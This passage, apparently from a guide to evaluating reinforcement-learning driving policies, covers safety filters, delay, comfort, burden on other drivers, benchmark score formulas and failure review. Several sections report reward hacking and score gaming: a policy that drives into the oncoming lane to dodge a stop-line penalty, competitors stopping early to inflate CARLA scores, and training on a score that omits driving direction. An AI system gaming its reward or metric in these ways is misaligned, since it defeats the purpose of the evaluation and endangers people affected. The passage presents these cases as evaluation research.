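| Version | Collisions, high density | Collisions, medium | Collisions, low | Average cost, high density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint or shield | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.44 |
| Constraint | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.23 |
| Constraint and shield | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.02 |
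| Constraint, shield and longer look-ahead in learning | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.02 |

In 400 episodes, a collision rate of 0.3% is about one collision and 1.0% is four. Over all three densities, the full method had about five collisions in 1,200 episodes, and so did the version with a constraint but no shield. These results show no sign that the shield prevented crashes, although a small difference would be hard to detect in so few episodes.

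Li and colleagues instead cite the average cost, which fell from 0.23 to 0.02 when they added the shield. But the cost includes the same kinds of decision that the shield blocks, such as steering back towards the ramp after merging, so some of the fall is automatic. The success rate has the same problem, because an episode counts as a success only if its cost stays below 0.5.

The traffic densities are also uncertain. The published formula for vehicle spacing gives longer gaps at the "high" density setting than at the "low" one. This may be a misprint, but anyone using the results would have to check the code. The researchers suggest using CVaR to reduce the remaining collisions.

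### A learned risk estimate at an intersection

*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* uses a learned filter. A second critic network estimates the future cost of each action. If the estimate exceeds 0.05, the program adjusts the steering and acceleration in up to 50 small steps, stopping once the estimate falls below that limit. The policy network also has an attention encoder that learns which surrounding vehicles matter most.

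The researchers report five training runs for each method, and 500 test episodes for each of three tasks at an unsignalled intersection. These are the average collision rates:

| Version | Left turn | Straight on | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method (soft actor-critic) | 20.4% | 14.6% | 12.6% |
| Constraint only | 17.4% | 11.6% | 8.8% |
| Constraint and action correction | 13.2% | 5.4% | 4.2% |
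| Attention encoder only | 4.8% | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| All three | 2.8% | 1.6% | 0.4% |

On the left turn, the attention encoder alone removed far more collisions than the constraint and correction did together. A reader who compared only the first and last rows could credit the risk method with an improvement that came mostly from encoding the traffic better.

Adding the risk method to the encoder helped. The reduction is clear for driving straight and turning right, but on the left turn it is small compared with the variation between runs. The share of cars that ran out of time on the left turn also rose from 0% to 1.4%, so the success rate rose only from 95.2% to 95.8%.

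Correcting actions appears to have reduced collisions beyond what the constraint achieved (second and third rows). This comparison is rough because the constraint-only version came from a separate software library. The researchers did not test the finished policy without its correction step, so we cannot tell from the results how safe the policy's own choices had become.

The cost function measures severity poorly. It predicts where vehicles will be and multiplies the cost of a predicted collision by the ego vehicle's speed. That makes sense when the ego vehicle drives into something, but an ego vehicle stopped in the middle of the intersection incurs no cost even if another car is about to hit its side at 14 m/s. The function also divides the total by the number of surrounding vehicles, so the same threat adds less cost in heavier traffic. The published collision rate counts leaving the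 road as a collision and does not include impact speeds.

### Eleven networks and one distance rule

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* uses a formula similar to the RSS distance to check whether the policy's chosen action is safe. The policy can speed up, hold its speed, slow down or change lanes. If the distances to nearby vehicles make its first choice unsafe, a second network chooses from the other three actions, and if that choice is also unsafe, a third network chooses from the remaining two. The framework has 11 networks, one for each possible set of remaining actions, but it checks the choices of at most three in any one decision. The researchers tested it in CARLA with the ego vehicle limited to 10 m/s, which is slow for a motorway.

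In normal merging traffic, the framework had no collisions in ten runs of 100 episodes, and 89.8% of merges succeeded. A second test added adversarial traffic, in which a car in the next lane might suddenly change lanes when the ego vehicle came close. The probability was one in nine for aggressive drivers, one in 27 for cautious drivers and zero for normal ones. The collision rate rose to 4.6%, compared with 38% for an ordinary policy without the gate. The success rates in this test are hard to interpret because, for several of the other methods, they are higher than the share of episodes without a collision, so some crashes must have counted as successes.

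The researchers tested the framework with parts removed only in an adversarial scenario on a two-lane road, not in merging. The full version avoided collisions in 92.9% of episodes, compared with 38.8% for the version without the gated networks. A single network whose actions had to pass the same distance rule avoided collisions in 87.5%, so most of the safety seems to come from that handwritten rule, and the extra networks add about five percentage points.

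However, the rule must cover cars close to a lane boundary. Without that part, the framework avoided collisions in only 37.7% of episodes. Sometimes there is also no good action available. When the ego vehicle is too close to the cars ahead and behind and has no room to change lanes, the gate only allows it to hold its speed. A car that suddenly cuts in can create this situation before the filter can prevent it.

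### Removing the filter

All three studies removed safety components before training and compared the resulting policies. This shows whether a component is useful in the whole process, but not how much a finished policy depends on it. The policy in the on-ramp study, for example, could depend on its shield, because the program stores the shield's replacement action in the training data instead of the policy's own choice. The policy may therefore never be trained on the consequences of its dangerous choices.

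A tester can separate the effects by training the policy both ways and testing each version both ways, with the same scenarios and random numbers:

| Trained with filter | Tested with filter | What the collision rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The complete system |
| Yes | No | What the policy learned while the filter protected it |
| No | No | What the policy learns without protection |
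| No | Yes | How well the filter corrects a policy that did not train with it |

If the collision rate rises from 0.5% to 8% when the tester switches off the filter, the policy relies on the filter for most of its safety. That may be acceptable in a vehicle that always has the filter, but the filter then needs the most thorough testing. A fifth test pairs the filter with a very simple policy, such as one that always tries to merge at once. If this combination is as safe as the learned policy with the filter, reinforcement learning has contributed little to safety, though it may still have made the merges faster.

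The tester should also record how often the filter intervenes and compare CVaR with and without it. A filter that acts in 2% of merges will hardly change the average braking forced on other vehicles, but it can greatly change the braking in the worst 5% of merges.

Filters look especially good when they can predict the simulated traffic accurately. Liu, Dang and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Highway Merging in Mixed Traffic Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested a filter that predicts other vehicles with the IDM and the lane-changing rule MOBIL, the standard traffic models in that kind of simulator. Without the filter, their policy collided in about eight of 90 episodes across three traffic densities. When the filter predicted seven or nine steps ahead, there were no collisions. The difference is probably real, but each density had only 30 test episodes, so the true collision rate at any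 one of them could still be nearly 10%. A fairer test would include cars that do not follow the filter's prediction model, such as the constant-speed and replayed cars in the test grid.

A filter can also cause collisions. If it wrongly predicts a conflict and brakes hard, the car behind may hit the ego vehicle. Running each scenario with and without the filter makes these cases easy to find, because only the filtered run ends in a crash. If the filter prevents 75 collisions and causes five, reporting only the net reduction of 70 leaves out five failures that the developers may be able to fix.

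## Measuring delay, comfort and the burden on other drivers

A car that stops on the ramp and stays there scores almost perfectly on the measures described so far, because it never hits anyone on the main road or makes anyone there brake. Bouton and colleagues' policy learned to do this in dense traffic, and a safety filter that brakes at every doubtful moment can have a similar effect. This delays the passenger and the drivers queuing behind, so the tester has to measure delay too.

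### Delay

delay = actual travel time − travel time of an unhindered run

A 200 m approach at 10 m/s takes 20 s, so a run that takes 34 s carries 14 s of delay.

Every policy's delay should be measured against the same unhindered run. If each policy were compared with its own time on an empty road, one that always drives at 5 m/s would take 40 s on an empty 200 m route. If it then took 44 s in traffic, it would have only 4 s of delay, even if other policies finished sooner. Where the law requires a stop, the unhindered run should include one. Stopping from 10 m/s and returning to that speed, both at 2 m/s², adds 5 s that should not count as the policy's delay.

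Episodes that time out have no final travel time, and leaving them out makes a hesitant policy look faster than it is. Suppose 900 of 1,000 merges have an average delay of 5 s and the other 100 reach a 60-second limit. Each of those 100 had already been delayed 40 s when it timed out, so the true average is at least 8.5 s. It is safer to report the median along with the time-out rate, because the median doesn't depend on how long the unfinished merges would have taken.

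The stalemate rate helps to explain why a car waited. It is the share of episodes in which the ego vehicle and another vehicle wait for each other. A workable rule is to count a stalemate when both vehicles stay below 0.5 m/s for at least three seconds while the conflict area is empty and nothing else blocks either of them. Some stalemates end before the time limit, and a car can time out without a stalemate if the traffic never leaves a gap.

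The other count is missed usable gaps. Suppose a turn needs a gap of at least 5 s, and the ego vehicle lets gaps of 3, 6, 4 and 7 s pass before taking one of 8 s. It missed two of the three usable gaps, so its policy caused much of the delay. If the first four gaps had all been shorter than 5 s, the traffic would have caused the delay. A gap should count as usable only if the ego vehicle could have seen it in time and, at a merge, reached it before the ramp ended.

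### Comfort

Passengers feel acceleration, jerk and sudden stops. Most published limits on these come from vehicle regulations, which set them for particular vehicles or manoeuvres. UN Regulation No. 157, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers systems that drive a car in its lane on motorway-type roads and can change lanes. The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles.

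| Quantity | Limit | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Combined sideways and lengthways acceleration | 2.4 m/s² | Vehicles with standing or unrestrained passengers (European Commission) |
| Jerk | 5 m/s³ | The same vehicles (European Commission) |
| Sideways acceleration, beyond that of the road's curve | 1 m/s² | Lane changes (UNECE) |
| Braking by the car changing lanes | 2 m/s² | Lane changes, except in an emergency (UNECE) |
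| Braking that counts as an emergency manoeuvre | Over 5 m/s² | All driving under the system (UNECE) |

A car that brakes at 2 m/s² while cornering at 1.5 m/s² has a combined acceleration of 2.5 m/s², which exceeds the first limit even though neither component does alone. Passengers wearing seat belts can tolerate more, so the first two limits are strict for an ordinary car.

Measured jerk depends heavily on the sampling interval. If a car goes from constant speed to braking at 1 m/s² within 0.1 seconds, its measured jerk is 10 m/s³ over a 0.1-second interval but 2 m/s³ over a 0.5-second interval. The tester should publish the interval and use the same one for every policy.

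To measure sudden stops, the tester can count each time the car brakes harder than 5 m/s², then rerun the episode without the vehicle it seemed to be braking for. If the car still brakes hard, the stop was a false alarm.

Policies with identical safety records can differ greatly in speed and comfort. *High-level Decisions from a Safe Maneuver Catalog with Reinforcement Learning* (Kamran, Ren and Lauer, 2021) compared merging policies with the same safety rule. The car entered the conflict area only if it could get clear even when the nearest approaching car accelerated at 4 m/s² up to 15 m/s, and otherwise it had to be able to stop short. The policies differed in how they approached while waiting. One kept its speed up and braked late, one slowed early, and one penalised all jerk equally. The learned policy chose an approach style every 0.6 seconds.

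None of them collided. These are the results in traffic averaging 8 m/s, where each driver had either a 10% or a 70% chance of being willing to yield:

| Approach | Time, 10% yield | Jerk cost, 10% yield | Time, 70% yield | Jerk cost, 70% yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late braking | 11.0 s | 27.9 | 9.2 s | 26.9 |
| Early slowing | 14.7 s | 8.8 | 12.2 s | 7.6 |
| Equal jerk penalty | 13.8 s | 1.9 | 12.8 s | 1.4 |
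| Learned | 13.3 s | 0.9 | 9.4 s | 1.7 |

The jerk cost is the average of the squared jerk above 5 m/s³, so one violent jolt raises it more than several mild ones. The published formula counts only positive jerk, which would let a car slam on its brakes without penalty. Taking the absolute value of jerk first would correct this for anyone reusing the measure.

On three of the four figures, the policy that slowed early did worse than the one with an equal jerk penalty, so cautious driving isn't necessarily comfortable. The table covers only the ego vehicle, and Kamran and colleagues do not report how much time the yielding drivers lost.

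### The burden on other drivers

The ego vehicle can burden other drivers by making the driver behind brake, delaying a whole queue, or reducing the number of vehicles that get through the junction.

The tester should record the follower's actual deceleration as well as the required deceleration (DRAC). A nervous driver may brake at 4 m/s² when 1.6 m/s² would be enough, and the next driver then has to respond to the harder braking.

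The tester measures the time lost in the queue by adding up the delay of every affected vehicle, with separate totals for the ramp and the main road. If the ego vehicle waits 14 s longer than necessary with five cars stuck behind it, those drivers lose up to 70 s in total.

Flow is the number of vehicles per hour that pass a line just beyond the junction. It is informative only when more vehicles arrive than can get through, because otherwise the flow out equals the flow in. One ego vehicle hardly changes it, so the tester has to let the policy drive a realistic share of the traffic. Suppose vehicles normally leave a queue every 2 s, or 1,800 an hour, but those driven by the policy take 2.5 s each. If the policy drives a fifth of the vehicles, the average rises to 2.1 s and the flow falls to about 1,710 an hour. These runs need to last many minutes, with new vehicles arriving throughout.

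### Rerunning the scene without the ego vehicle

A follower might have braked anyway for a slow lorry ahead. To isolate the ego vehicle's effect, the tester can run each scene with and without the ego vehicle and subtract the results. If the follower brakes at up to 3.1 m/s² and passes the line after 31 s with the ego vehicle present, but brakes at up to 0.6 m/s² and passes after 28 s without it, the ego vehicle added 2.5 m/s² of braking and 3 s of delay. Repeating the subtraction for every vehicle gives the total burden.

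The runs with and without the ego vehicle must use the same starting positions, arrivals and driver characteristics. Each simulated driver also needs a separate sequence of random numbers. If the drivers share one sequence, removing the ego vehicle changes the other drivers' later random choices, and the difference between the runs includes that noise.

Even a perfect merge takes up road space, so part of the burden is unavoidable. A third run, in which a reference driver makes the same merge, shows how much. If the policy delays other drivers by 12 s in total and the reference driver delays them by 8 s, the policy's excess burden is 4 s.

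The subtraction is reliable only if the traffic model realistically reproduces how other drivers react to the ego vehicle. Log replay always gives a burden of zero, even when the ego vehicle cuts in a metre ahead of someone. The IDM can also distort the result, because its vehicles brake instantly and sometimes harder than a real car could.

The choice of traffic model can determine the measured burden, as the simulator in Kamran and colleagues' study shows. Its cars used the IDM to follow one another but ignored the ego vehicle unless they were programmed to be cooperative. A cooperative car set its desired speed to zero when the ego vehicle came near the conflict area. In a rerun, the direct burden on uncooperative drivers would therefore be zero however aggressively the ego vehicle merged, and the burden on cooperative drivers would mostly reflect how the programmers had defined yielding.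 A tester should repeat the subtraction with at least two traffic models that react to the ego vehicle, and also report DRAC, which can be calculated without assuming how drivers respond.

Researchers cannot rerun real traffic, so the nearest substitute is to compare automated and human drivers in similar encounters. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Xu and colleagues) does this with recordings from Waymo and Lyft, using safety and efficiency measures calculated for merging and crossing conflicts.

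### What regulations allow

Under UNECE Regulation No. 157, an automated car should aim not to make an approaching driver brake. Where traffic makes some braking necessary, the limit for an ordinary lane change is 3.0 m/s², unless more specific traffic rules apply. The braking must also leave a gap at least as long as the distance the automated car travels in one second. In the calculation, the approaching driver starts braking after 0.4 s if the automated car had the approaching vehicle's full width in view for at least one second of sideways movement before the lane-change manoeuvre began, and after 1.4 s otherwise.

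If the automated car holds its speed, these conditions give

minimum gap = Δv × B + Δv² / (2 × 3.0) + v × 1.0

where v is the automated car's speed, Δv the closing speed and B the 0.4 or 1.4 s. For a car at 18 m/s with a follower at 25 m/s, the minimum is 29 m or 36 m. A manoeuvre that began with a 15 m gap would fail, although DRAC would be only 1.6 m/s². Comparing DRAC with the 3.0 m/s² limit is therefore not a valid test of compliance. The tester also has to measure the gap when the manoeuvre starts. At a closing speed of 7 m/s, measuring two seconds late makes the gap look 14 m shorter.

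| Manoeuvre | Braking value | Time before braking | Other condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lane change (UNECE) | 3.0 m/s² | 0.4 or 1.4 s | Gap of 1.0 s remains |
| Lane change to reach a safe stop after a failure or an unanswered request to take over (UNECE) | 3.7 m/s² (a target) | 0, 0.4 or 1.4 s | Gap of 0.5 or 1.0 s remains |
| Turning into or across traffic with priority (European Commission) | 3 m/s² | 1.5 s | Others should not have to brake; minimum TTC applies |

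If the follower is no faster than the automated car, the UNECE regulation requires an ordinary lane change to start with a gap behind of at least one second at the follower's speed. In the dense CARLA traffic, at 6.6 m/s, that is 6.6 m. The regulation's minimum following distance adds about 8 m ahead, so a 5 m car needs a gap of roughly 20 m to merge. The average gap in that traffic was 13 m. The system may begin the procedure and signal when enough space is "expected to become available shortly", but it may start to move across only when it expects the space to stay free. The regulation also bars it from braking harder for two seconds after a lane change that leaves the driver behind too little headway, with exceptions such as avoiding a collision.

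These values come from the version in force since January 2023. A later proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, would limit ordinary lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of approaching vehicles.

The EU regulation adopts the UN lane-change values and also applies them when a fully automated vehicle enters a motorway. For turns and crossings on dry roads, it sets a minimum time to collision based on braking at 3 m/s² after a 1.5 s reaction. A driver approaching a crossing at 14 m/s would therefore need 54 m to stop, a distance covered in 3.8 s at the original speed. The European Commission allows a vehicle turning across oncoming traffic to rely on this minimum if traffic density justifies it, which suggests that drivers with priority may sometimes have to slow down. Manufacturers may use other parameters if they document them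 and show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) left the values unchanged but replaced the diagram for turns and crossings and added rules for automated parking.

A UN forum approved a broader regulation on automated driving, No. 185, in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the regulation relies more on manufacturers' safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

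The draft also covers unreasonable disruption of traffic. In April 2026 the UK proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), that would treat joining from an on-ramp as normal interaction even though other drivers have to adjust their speed.

### How assertive a policy should be

A policy that never made anyone slow down might hardly ever merge in dense traffic, especially among drivers like Isele's, who gave way only under pressure. Waiting also delays the cars behind. If one policy waits 14 s and holds up five cars behind it, and all six vehicles lose 14 s each, the total delay is 84 s. If another policy goes at once and ten main-road drivers lose 2 s each, the total is 20 s. Tian and colleagues also warn that cautious driving on a ramp can reduce the road's capacity.

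Cautious driving may also create risks. BehaviorBench's self-play policy caused more collisions among cautious drivers than among normal ones. In 252 of 319 rear-end crashes cited by Tian and colleagues, a human driver hit a vehicle with an automated system from behind. Unexpected braking could explain some of these rear-end crashes, but the counts alone don't establish the cause.

The objection to assertive driving is that the merging car creates a risk that the driver behind did not choose but has to deal with. If the gap is 15 m and closing at 7 m/s, a follower who looks away for 2.2 s will hit the merging car without braking. A simulation misses this danger if its followers always brake immediately.

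Kamran and colleagues' results suggest that a policy can save time by recognising drivers who are already yielding. The learned policy merged 3.4 s faster than the one with an equal jerk penalty when 70% of drivers were willing to yield, but only 0.5 s faster when 10% were. Giving the policy the last 2.4 s of positions and speeds, rather than only the current ones, cut the average time from 15.9 s to 14.1 s and reduced jerk. But the cooperative cars stopped whenever the ego vehicle came near, so the experiment cannot show how much pressure real drivers need before they make room.

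Few studies measure the burden that a learned policy places on other drivers. In their survey, Tian and colleagues judge policies by five criteria, including "unselfishness", which they define as the ability to consider and accommodate other drivers' intentions. They counted 8 of 16 ramp studies and 4 of 18 intersection studies that addressed unselfishness, compared with 14 and 17 that addressed driving efficiency. These figures probably overstate how often researchers measure the burden on others, because the survey usually credits a study with unselfishness for training several vehicles together to maximise a shared return. A shared return can rise even when one driver loses 10 s, if six others gain 2 s each.

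A tester can measure the trade-off between delay and the burden on other drivers by running a policy at several levels of assertiveness and recording the total delay and the braking forced on others in the worst 5% of merges. Suppose a patient setting gives 14 s of delay and 1.5 m/s² of forced braking, a firmer one gives 6 s and 2.8 m/s², and the most aggressive gives 8 s and 4.5 m/s². The aggressive setting causes more delay than the firm one because its abrupt merges disrupt the main road. It also forces harder braking, so there is no reason to choose it. The choice between the other two depends on whether saving 8 s of delay justifies an extra 1.3 m/s² of braking by main-road drivers.

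## Combining the measures and reviewing individual failures

By this stage, a tester has collision counts, near misses, worst-case braking, delay, jerk and the burden on others for every cell of the test grid. Benchmarks usually condense results like these into one score to rank policies. The ranking depends on the formula. Two policies with the same score can also fail in different ways, so someone has to watch individual episodes as well.

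### The CARLA driving score

The CARLA Leaderboard is a public competition in which policies drive set routes in the CARLA simulator. CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* gives the score for one route as

driving score = R × P

where R is the percentage of the route completed. P starts at 1, and every infraction multiplies it by a coefficient: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for a vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign. A car that completes 80% of a route, runs one red light and hits one vehicle scores 80 × 0.70 × 0.60, or 33.6. Distance driven off the road earns nothing. The overall score is the average over all routes.

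No single crash reduces this score to zero. A car that hits a pedestrian and still finishes the route scores 50, while one that drives faultlessly but gets stuck 40% of the way scores 40.

On long routes, the repeated multiplication also rewards giving up. If each kilometre multiplies P by an average of I, a car that covers a share x of a route L km long scores about 100 × x × I^(xL). The best place to stop is then

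x = −1 / (L × ln I)

or the end of the route if this is above 1. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, estimated I at 0.43 for their own policy on routes of about 10.3 km, which puts the best stopping point at 1.2 km. When the policy drove on, it completed 69% of the average route and scored 0.96. When they made it stop after about 1.5 km, it completed 11% and scored 5.10.

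In March 2025, the CARLA Leaderboard changed the penalty because competitors were stopping early on purpose. CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* uses

P = 1 / (1 + sum of [coefficient × number of infractions])

with coefficients that include 1.0 for a pedestrian, 0.7 for a vehicle, 0.4 for a red light and 0.25 for a stop sign. At a steady rate of infractions, driving on now always raises the score. Stopping can still pay just before a hard manoeuvre, though. A car that has covered 90% of a route without an infraction scores 90 if it stops in front of a congested merge. If it merges, hits a car and finishes the route, it scores 100/1.7, or 59. Stopping therefore gives the higher average score whenever the chance of that collision is above 24%.

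Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed a different correction, which bases the penalty on infractions per kilometre. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) uses it for long routes. A driving score means little unless testers state which version of the formula they used.

### The nuPlan closed-loop score

The nuPlan score multiplies some terms and averages others:

scenario score = product of multiplied terms × (5 × TTC + 5 × progress + 4 × speed + 2 × comfort) / 16

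Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, list the values each term can take:

| Term | Role | Value |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collision | Multiplied | 0 for a road user, 0.5 for an object such as a traffic cone, 1 for none |
| Drivable area | Multiplied | 0 if the car leaves it, otherwise 1 |
| Driving direction | Multiplied | 0 after more than 6 m against oncoming traffic, 0.5 after more than 2 m, otherwise 1 |
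| Minimum progress | Multiplied | 0 if below 20% of the human driver's progress, otherwise 1 |
| Time to collision (TTC) | Weight 5 | 1 if it stays above 0.95 s, otherwise 0 |
| Progress | Weight 5 | Share of the human driver's progress, up to 1 |
| Speed limit | Weight 4 | Falls with the size and length of the violation |
| Comfort | Weight 2 | 1 if every quantity stays within its limit, otherwise 0 |

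Suppose a car makes 90% of the human driver's progress, obeys the speed limit and rides comfortably. If its lowest TTC is 1.0 s, it scores 15.5/16, or 0.97. If its lowest TTC is 0.9 s, it scores 0.66. It would also score 0.97 if its TTC never fell below 4 s, so the score cannot distinguish a large safety margin from a bare pass.

*Driving on Registers* (2026) points out that averaged terms in a score of this kind allow trade-offs, for example between comfort and progress, while a zero in a multiplied term makes the whole score zero. But that zero applies to only one scenario, and the benchmark then averages over all scenarios. A policy that drives perfectly in 11 of every 16 scenarios and crashes in the other five scores 69 out of 100. So does a policy that never crashes and loses points only because its TTC falls below 0.95 s in every scenario. *nuPlan-R* (2025) adds a success rate, the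 share of scenarios with a score above zero, which would be 69% for the first policy and 100% for the second.

The nuPlan score also has no term for red lights, so a policy could run one at an empty junction without lowering its score. *V-Max* adds such a term, but *GRID-Planner* (2026) reports nuPlan results without a separate check for red-light violations because its data on signals are limited.

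Gaps like this matter more once developers train on the score. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied a related benchmark, NAVSIM, whose original score gives no weight to driving direction. They built 42 pairs of paths that matched on everything the score measured. One path in each pair ran against the traffic, for 8.8 m on average. The mean difference in score within pairs was 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

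Reinforcement learning on this score raised one driving model's result from 0.863 to 0.905, while its compliance with driving direction, which the score omits, fell from 0.980 to 0.967. Another model improved on both, so training on an incomplete score does not always make the unscored behaviour worse. On nuPlan, reinforcement learning raised a third model's score by 3 to 7 points, but its average peak jerk also rose slightly, while the pass-or-fail comfort term hardly changed.

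### Two policies with nearly the same score

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* shows how much a single score can hide. The researchers trained two policies by self-play on the map of Tartu. One used a Deep Sets network, which compresses everything nearby into a fixed-size summary. The other used a Transformer, which can relate each object to every other. On CARLA's testing routes they scored almost the same:

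| | Deep Sets | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 30 | 29 |
| Route completed | 56% | 84% |
| Average infraction penalty (P) | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Collisions with vehicles per km | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Driving off the road, per km | 3.28 | 0.72 |
| Red-light violations per km | 1.18 | 2.20 |
| Stop-sign violations per km | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Blocked, per km | 0.60 | 0.14 |

The Deep Sets policy hit other vehicles eight times as often as the Transformer and kept getting stuck. The Transformer got much further but ran nearly twice as many red lights per kilometre. A developer would have to fix different problems in each policy, but couldn't identify them from their scores of 30 and 29.

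The ranking also changes with the set of routes. Deep Sets led by 27 to 17 on a second set, and the Transformer led by 23 to 18 on a third. The Transformer had fewer vehicle collisions per kilometre on all three sets.

Multiplying the averages in the table gives about 34 for both policies, not their scores of 30 and 29, because CARLA multiplies the measures for each route before averaging across routes. Readers therefore need the results for each route to reconstruct the score.

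### What the violations looked like

The Tartu researchers inspected 110 of the Transformer's red-light violations. In about 84%, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. Their training penalised a car for touching a red stop line, but CARLA penalises a car that has not fully entered the intersection when the light changes. Local law determines whether these cases would be offences on a real road.

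The other 16% were reward hacking. The simulated stop line covered only the lane leading into the intersection, so the policy moved into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the line and ran the red light without a penalty. An audit of the reward formula might not have found this, because the fault was the length of the stop line on the map. The researchers suggest also penalising the policy whenever it drives through an intersection on red.

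CARLA's score multiplies P by 0.70 whether a car drives towards oncoming traffic or is caught by a changing light, although the first is far more dangerous.

They also watched 117 stop-sign violations and sorted them by danger. In 62%, there was no vehicle the car needed to give way to. In 24%, the car stopped to give way, but before or after the proper place. In the remaining 14%, or about 16 cases, it did not stop and created a dangerous situation. The training reward had no penalty for crossing a stop line, because most such lines in Tartu mean "give way" and the map did not distinguish them from lines that require a stop. A results table should give both the total number of violations, which measures obedience, and the number of dangerous ones.

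### A conflict without a collision

Some of the study's most useful evidence comes from runs that a benchmark would count as successes. The researchers staged 63 conflicts between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line, timed so that the two would collide if both held their speed. The same policy drove both cars, and there were no collisions. But the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the conflicts, even though it had priority.

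If a coin toss had decided each outcome, about a fifth of such tests would show a split at least this uneven. The policy had learned to avoid the other car without learning which car should go first. This works when copies of the policy drive both cars, because each adjusts to the other.

Suppose instead that a person is driving at 14 m/s on the main road and the policy's car pulls out 30 m ahead. A copy of the policy would react within a tenth of a second and could stop by braking at 3.4 m/s², which the simulator allows. A person who takes 1.5 s to react would have only 9 m left and would need to brake at 10.9 m/s², too hard for an ordinary car. Most drivers with priority also do not expect to brake. The policy might notice and pull back in time. The staged tests did not check this, but they could if the main-road car were replaced with one that holds its speed.

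A policy driving on the main road can also cause trouble, because slowing to let a waiting car out may surprise the driver behind.

The researchers then hid the stop lines from the policy and repeated all 63 conflicts. The same car gave way as before in 62 of them, and in the other, the side-road car gave way where it had previously gone first. The policy was evidently not using the lines to determine which car should yield. Testers can use this method for any rule that depends on a sign or signal. Moving the stop line to the other road is a stronger test, because a policy that follows priority rules should then change which car yields.

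The study staged other checks of traffic rules for the Transformer policy:

| Situation | Scenarios | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turn that starts in the wrong lane | 128 | Changed to the correct lane before turning in all but one |
| Pedestrian waiting at a crossing | 64 | Stopped in 39% |
| Pedestrian already walking across | 64 | Stopped in 14%, passed behind in 71%, passed in front in 15% |

The researchers count passing behind the pedestrian as yielding, which gives a yielding rate of 85% in the last row. If yielding required the car to stop, the rate would be 14%. A rule check therefore needs a definition of compliance as precise as the definition of fault in a collision test.

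### How to review failures

A review starts with a random sample from each type of failure, such as collisions, leaving the road, time-outs and rule violations. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* instead examined the worst 0.5% in each category. The worst cases are worth adding, but they can't be used to estimate how common each cause is. A random sample of 30 failures has a 96% chance of including at least one example of a cause that accounts for a tenth of failures of that type. Estimating each cause's share requires a larger sample. If the 110 red-light violations were a random sample, the true share of reward hacking could be from about 10% to 24%.

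Next, the tester reruns each failure several times with the same settings. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) explains that CARLA can behave differently in runs with identical inputs. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz and colleagues found a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA to be potentially flaky, meaning that the result may change from run to run. A failure that occurs in two runs out of ten may still be the policy's fault, because a policy that leaves too little room may crash only when small differences in timing are unfavorable.

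The tester then assigns each failure a cause:

| Cause | How to check | Example from the Tartu study |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | See whether the failure earns more reward than the safe alternative | Driving round a red stop line |
| Skill | See whether a better controller could avoid it from the same position | Turning away from the road edge so sharply that the rear of the car hits it |
| Missing information | Compare what the policy received with what was in the scene | Hitting light poles that the policy could not observe |
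| Other driver | Replace the traffic model and rerun | A head-on crash after a simulated driver entered the policy's lane |
| Starting state | Look at the first moments of the episode | A vehicle that appeared inside or just in front of the policy's car |
| Scoring rule | Compare the benchmark's definition with the one used in training | The light turning red after the car crossed the line |

In the study's Waymax tests, 20% of the 56 failures the researchers examined began with a vehicle appearing inside or just in front of the policy's car. Training cannot fix these failures. In another 11%, the policy's car moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it from the side or behind. Some of these collisions may not count against the policy under rules that assign fault by point of contact.

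Rerunning a failure in other simulators can help separate policy faults from simulator faults. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a failure as valid only if it recurs in all three simulators used in the study. This rule removes many false alarms, but it would also discard a real weakness, such as skidding, that only one simulator models well. It is safer to group unrepeated failures separately than to delete them.

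The layer that turns the policy's plan into motion needs the same check. Zhu and colleagues tested one driving model on 288 scenes, with either a tracking controller following its plans or the simulator moving the car exactly along them. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score by 0.218 with the controller but lowered it by 0.236 without it.

Finally, the tester watches a random sample of successes, because the priority problem in Tartu appeared only in runs without a collision. If 60 random successes contain no dangerous behaviour, it could still occur in up to about 5% of successes. Two people should classify the same episodes separately and compare their answers before learning which policy was driving.

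### A scorecard for two policies

Suppose two policies, Patient and Brisk, have each attempted 10,000 dense merges and 500 staged priority conflicts. The limits below are examples. For collisions and priority violations, the tester compares the limit with the highest rate consistent with the results at 95% confidence, so a policy cannot pass just because the test was short.

| Measure | Limit | Patient | Brisk |
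|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 0.10% | 3 (up to 0.08%) | 18 (up to 0.27%) |
| Taking another driver's priority | 1% | 0 (up to 0.6%) | 0 (up to 0.6%) |
| Follower's braking, average of worst 5% | 3.0 m/s² | 2.2 m/s² | 2.9 m/s² |
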